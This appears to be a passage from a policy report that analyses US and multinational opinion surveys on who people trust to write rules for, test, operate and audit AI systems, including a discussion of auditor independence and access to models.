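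Gallup got different answers when it asked who should write the safety rules. Fifty-four per cent chose the government and 53 per cent wanted companies to agree on shared rules, while only 16 per cent would let each company write its own. More than twice as many would let a company test its own product. Many people therefore seem to distinguish between setting a standard and checking whether a company has met it.

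Two surveys asked about trust more generally. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), respondents picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Fathom's *New Poll* (2026) reports whom people trusted to lead "the AI transition". The table compares these results with Gallup's, in percentages. A dash means the published summary gives no figure.

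| Survey | Role | Independent experts | Government | International body | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Test AI systems before release | 72 | 48 | – | 37 |
| Navigator Research | Regulate AI | 48 | 33 (a new federal agency) | 21 | 21 |
| Fathom | Lead the AI transition | 71 | 51 (federal agencies) | – | 61 |

Independent experts came first each time. Fathom promotes independent verification, so it has an interest in that result, although it says it takes no money from corporations. Gallup and Navigator found the same order at the top, so Fathom's wording is unlikely to have produced the result.

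Trust in companies varied far more, from 21 to 61 per cent, partly because Navigator's respondents had only three choices. The role matters too, since someone might trust technology companies to lead a transition they are already leading but not to inspect themselves. Fathom also asked about "tech companies", a broader and more familiar group than the AI company leaders whom 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted little or not at all.

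More people may choose international bodies when the question describes them as scientific. Navigator gave the example of an organisation run by the United Nations, and about one in five people chose it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The three leading answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies.

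Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. The 15 per cent who scored lowest chose technology companies first, while the 24 per cent who scored highest preferred international and independent scientific organisations. Nobody tested whether briefing the low scorers would reduce their trust in companies, and their preference might instead reflect that they were younger and less educated than average. People who worked in technology or used AI every day were also more open to a role for companies, so familiarity with AI does not always go with distrust of the industry.

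### RAND's survey

RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults through its American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Respondents rated out of 10 how important it was that "the most capable AI systems" be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity. Seventy-eight per cent gave a 6 or higher, and 48 per cent gave a 10.

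Respondents then chose whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices, in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the substantive answers, the multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular and together received more than half. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

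If the two partnerships together received more than half of the substantive answers, the more popular one received more than a quarter of them. "None of the above" was more common than either, so at least about a fifth of all respondents must have chosen it.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That plausibly describes some respondents, but others may have distrusted every option. In Navigator's poll, 17 per cent trusted none of the listed bodies to regulate AI. RAND's list of candidates included no non-profit, university or independent auditor, even though its question about monitoring gave a non-profit organisation as an example of a responsible overseer. A respondent who wanted one of these had to choose a partnership or "none of the above". In a 2019 survey by GovAI, a research centre, Americans most trusted university researchers (50 per cent) and the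 US military (49 per cent) to develop and manage AI, neither of which was on RAND's list.

Answers to this question are weak evidence of whom people want as an auditor, because an operator runs the system and an auditor checks the operator. Someone who wanted Google to run its own models under strict government inspection would have chosen "private firms", and the paper would have counted them as favouring oversight by industry.

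Sargent and colleagues chose the phrase "manage and operate" deliberately. They argue that the public finds questions about operation easier to judge than abstract questions about governance, and that many proposals for controlling advanced AI would restrict who may operate it. These are reasonable grounds for asking the question, but they do not support the paper's conclusion that many Americans regard international and multiparty bodies as "trusted providers of effective AI oversight". It is safer to conclude that, among people who chose one of the options, partnerships were more popular operators than a single government or company.

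The paper's best evidence comes from a regression that relates people's views to their choice, holding age, income, sex and their other attitudes constant. Each additional point in how important respondents rated monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23 per cent. It raised the odds for the US government by about 12 per cent and lowered them for private firms by about 9 per cent. People who cared most about monitoring were therefore drawn to the multinational option, which suggests that some of them had oversight in mind.

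Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 per cent and private firms by about 11 per cent. It had no clear effect on the odds of choosing either kind of partnership. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72 per cent rated US leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. An inspection agency with Chinese members would probably face more resistance than the popularity of a "multinational partnership" suggests, because respondents could imagine any partners they liked.

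### The experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg tested the choice between public and private authority more carefully in their conjoint experiment. Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

Participants chose about 56 per cent of the proposals that aimed for safety and 44 per cent of those that aimed for innovation, a gap of 12 points. These percentages are shares of proposals, so they do not show what share of people put safety first.

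The 12-point gap also understates how often participants chose safety when one proposal aimed for safety and the other for innovation. In about 43 per cent of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57 per cent, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 / 0.57), which means participants chose safety about 60 per cent of the time.

Citizens preferred government authorities to technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about the same margin. In a direct comparison, that margin corresponds to a split of roughly 53 to 47. A government might lose less support by offering voters a safe system run by industry than by offering a public system designed for innovation. The table shows how the preferences varied by country.

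| Country | Who should develop the rules | Where the rules should apply |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Technology firms, by a small margin | Internationally |
| China | Government | Nationally |
| Germany | Government | Internationally |
| India | No clear preference | Internationally |
| South Africa | No clear preference | Internationally |
| United Kingdom | Government | Internationally |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

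Participants in every country leaned towards safety, although the gap in China could be due to chance. Brazilian participants preferred self-regulation only for AI in the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state is less able to govern a complex technology.

The preference for government also seems to have grown during the experiment. Compared with the first subject participants considered, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the preference averaged only about 3 points, it must have been about 1 point in the first subject. People may have needed some practice to form a view on who should be in charge, and a poll that asks only once would not provide that practice.

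Participants read that certain actors would be "developing the proposed regulation", which means writing the rules, so this question, like RAND's, is not about who inspects. Different groups can do each job, as in Illinois, where legislators wrote the state's law and left the audits to private firms. An American who preferred government authority in the experiment could therefore also be one of the 72 per cent who want independent experts to do the testing.

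### Auditors whom the developer pays

The Illinois bill provides for an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, but no pollster seems to have asked in 2026 whether people would trust one. Neither Verasight's nor Gallup's question about independent review mentioned payment. "Independent experts" sounds reassuring partly because respondents can imagine someone with no ties to the company, such as a university scientist. Support might fall if the question described a firm that hopes the developer will rehire it next year.

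Financial audits are the obvious comparison, because companies normally pay for their own. Accounting Today's *Institutional investors trust audits, but want independence* reports on a survey that asked investors what would most increase their confidence in company disclosures. The most common answer was clearer standards and reporting frameworks (44 per cent), while 38 per cent mentioned stronger regulatory requirements. This suggests that people can trust an auditor paid by the company it audits if they know which rules the auditor follows. But the survey came from a body that represents the audit industry, and professional investors know far more about auditing than most citizens do.

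*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that AI auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. A poll respondent who compares AI audits with financial ones may therefore be trusting AI auditors to follow rules that don't yet exist.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends limits on auditors' financial interests like those in the Illinois bill, and public registers of their affiliations and financial stakes. It treats income from one client as a problem if that income could reasonably appear to threaten the auditor's independence. Few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations, so an auditor could easily depend this much on one of them. If five such companies each provided an equal share of an auditor's income, it would lose a fifth of that income by offending one of them.

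A state could remove most of this pressure by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself. Developers would still pay for the audits but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. A survey experiment could easily test whether citizens care who picks the auditor, by telling a random half of respondents that the company does and the other half that a public body does.

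### Wanting oversight without trusting the overseers

Two-thirds of Americans think government policy certainly or probably won't ensure that people use AI appropriately, according to a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026). Most don't trust AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own either. These doubts are compatible with the support of large majorities for mandatory oversight.

People who don't take companies at their word have a reason to want them inspected. People who distrust the government may still want Congress to act, even if they expect it to fail. CBS asked respondents what government policy would achieve, but not whether there should be one.

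Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge the safety of a model at the centre of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Thirty per cent said the government, 14 per cent said Anthropic, and the rest had no opinion. The question measured only relative trust, so many of the 30 per cent may not have trusted the government much.

Lundgren and Tallberg's results fit this explanation. Across the seven countries, people with little trust in government supported AI regulation about as much as people with a lot of trust. But those who trusted their government had a stronger preference for putting it, rather than technology firms, in charge. Whether to have oversight and who should provide it are therefore partly separate questions, so a campaign that discredited the inspectors might not reduce support for inspections.

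People who distrust both sides have good reason to prefer an auditor who depends on neither. But an auditor independent of the company can do little without access, which developers largely control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* explains that developers decide who may examine their models and how. Outsiders often get only *black-box access*, which lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs but not look inside. This is not enough for many rigorous audits. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

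An auditor with no financial ties to a developer can therefore still see only what the developer allows. The most practical remedy is a law that compels access, as the Illinois bill does for materials the auditor reasonably needs, but this again involves the government, which many citizens distrust. Dividing the work would limit the power of each side. Officials could require the company to open its records to independent experts, but not read the records themselves, and the experts could examine them and publish what they found. The experts would need legal protection against retaliation by the company, and they would have to keep users' data and trade secrets confidential.

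This division would work less well for compute monitoring. Gallup asked who should test AI systems, which clearly calls for scientific expertise. Entering a data centre unannounced or keeping a national record of chip locations requires legal authority more than expertise, and some of the information could interest a foreign intelligence service. Citizens who want scientists to test a chatbot might prefer a government inspector for this work, or might trust nobody with it.
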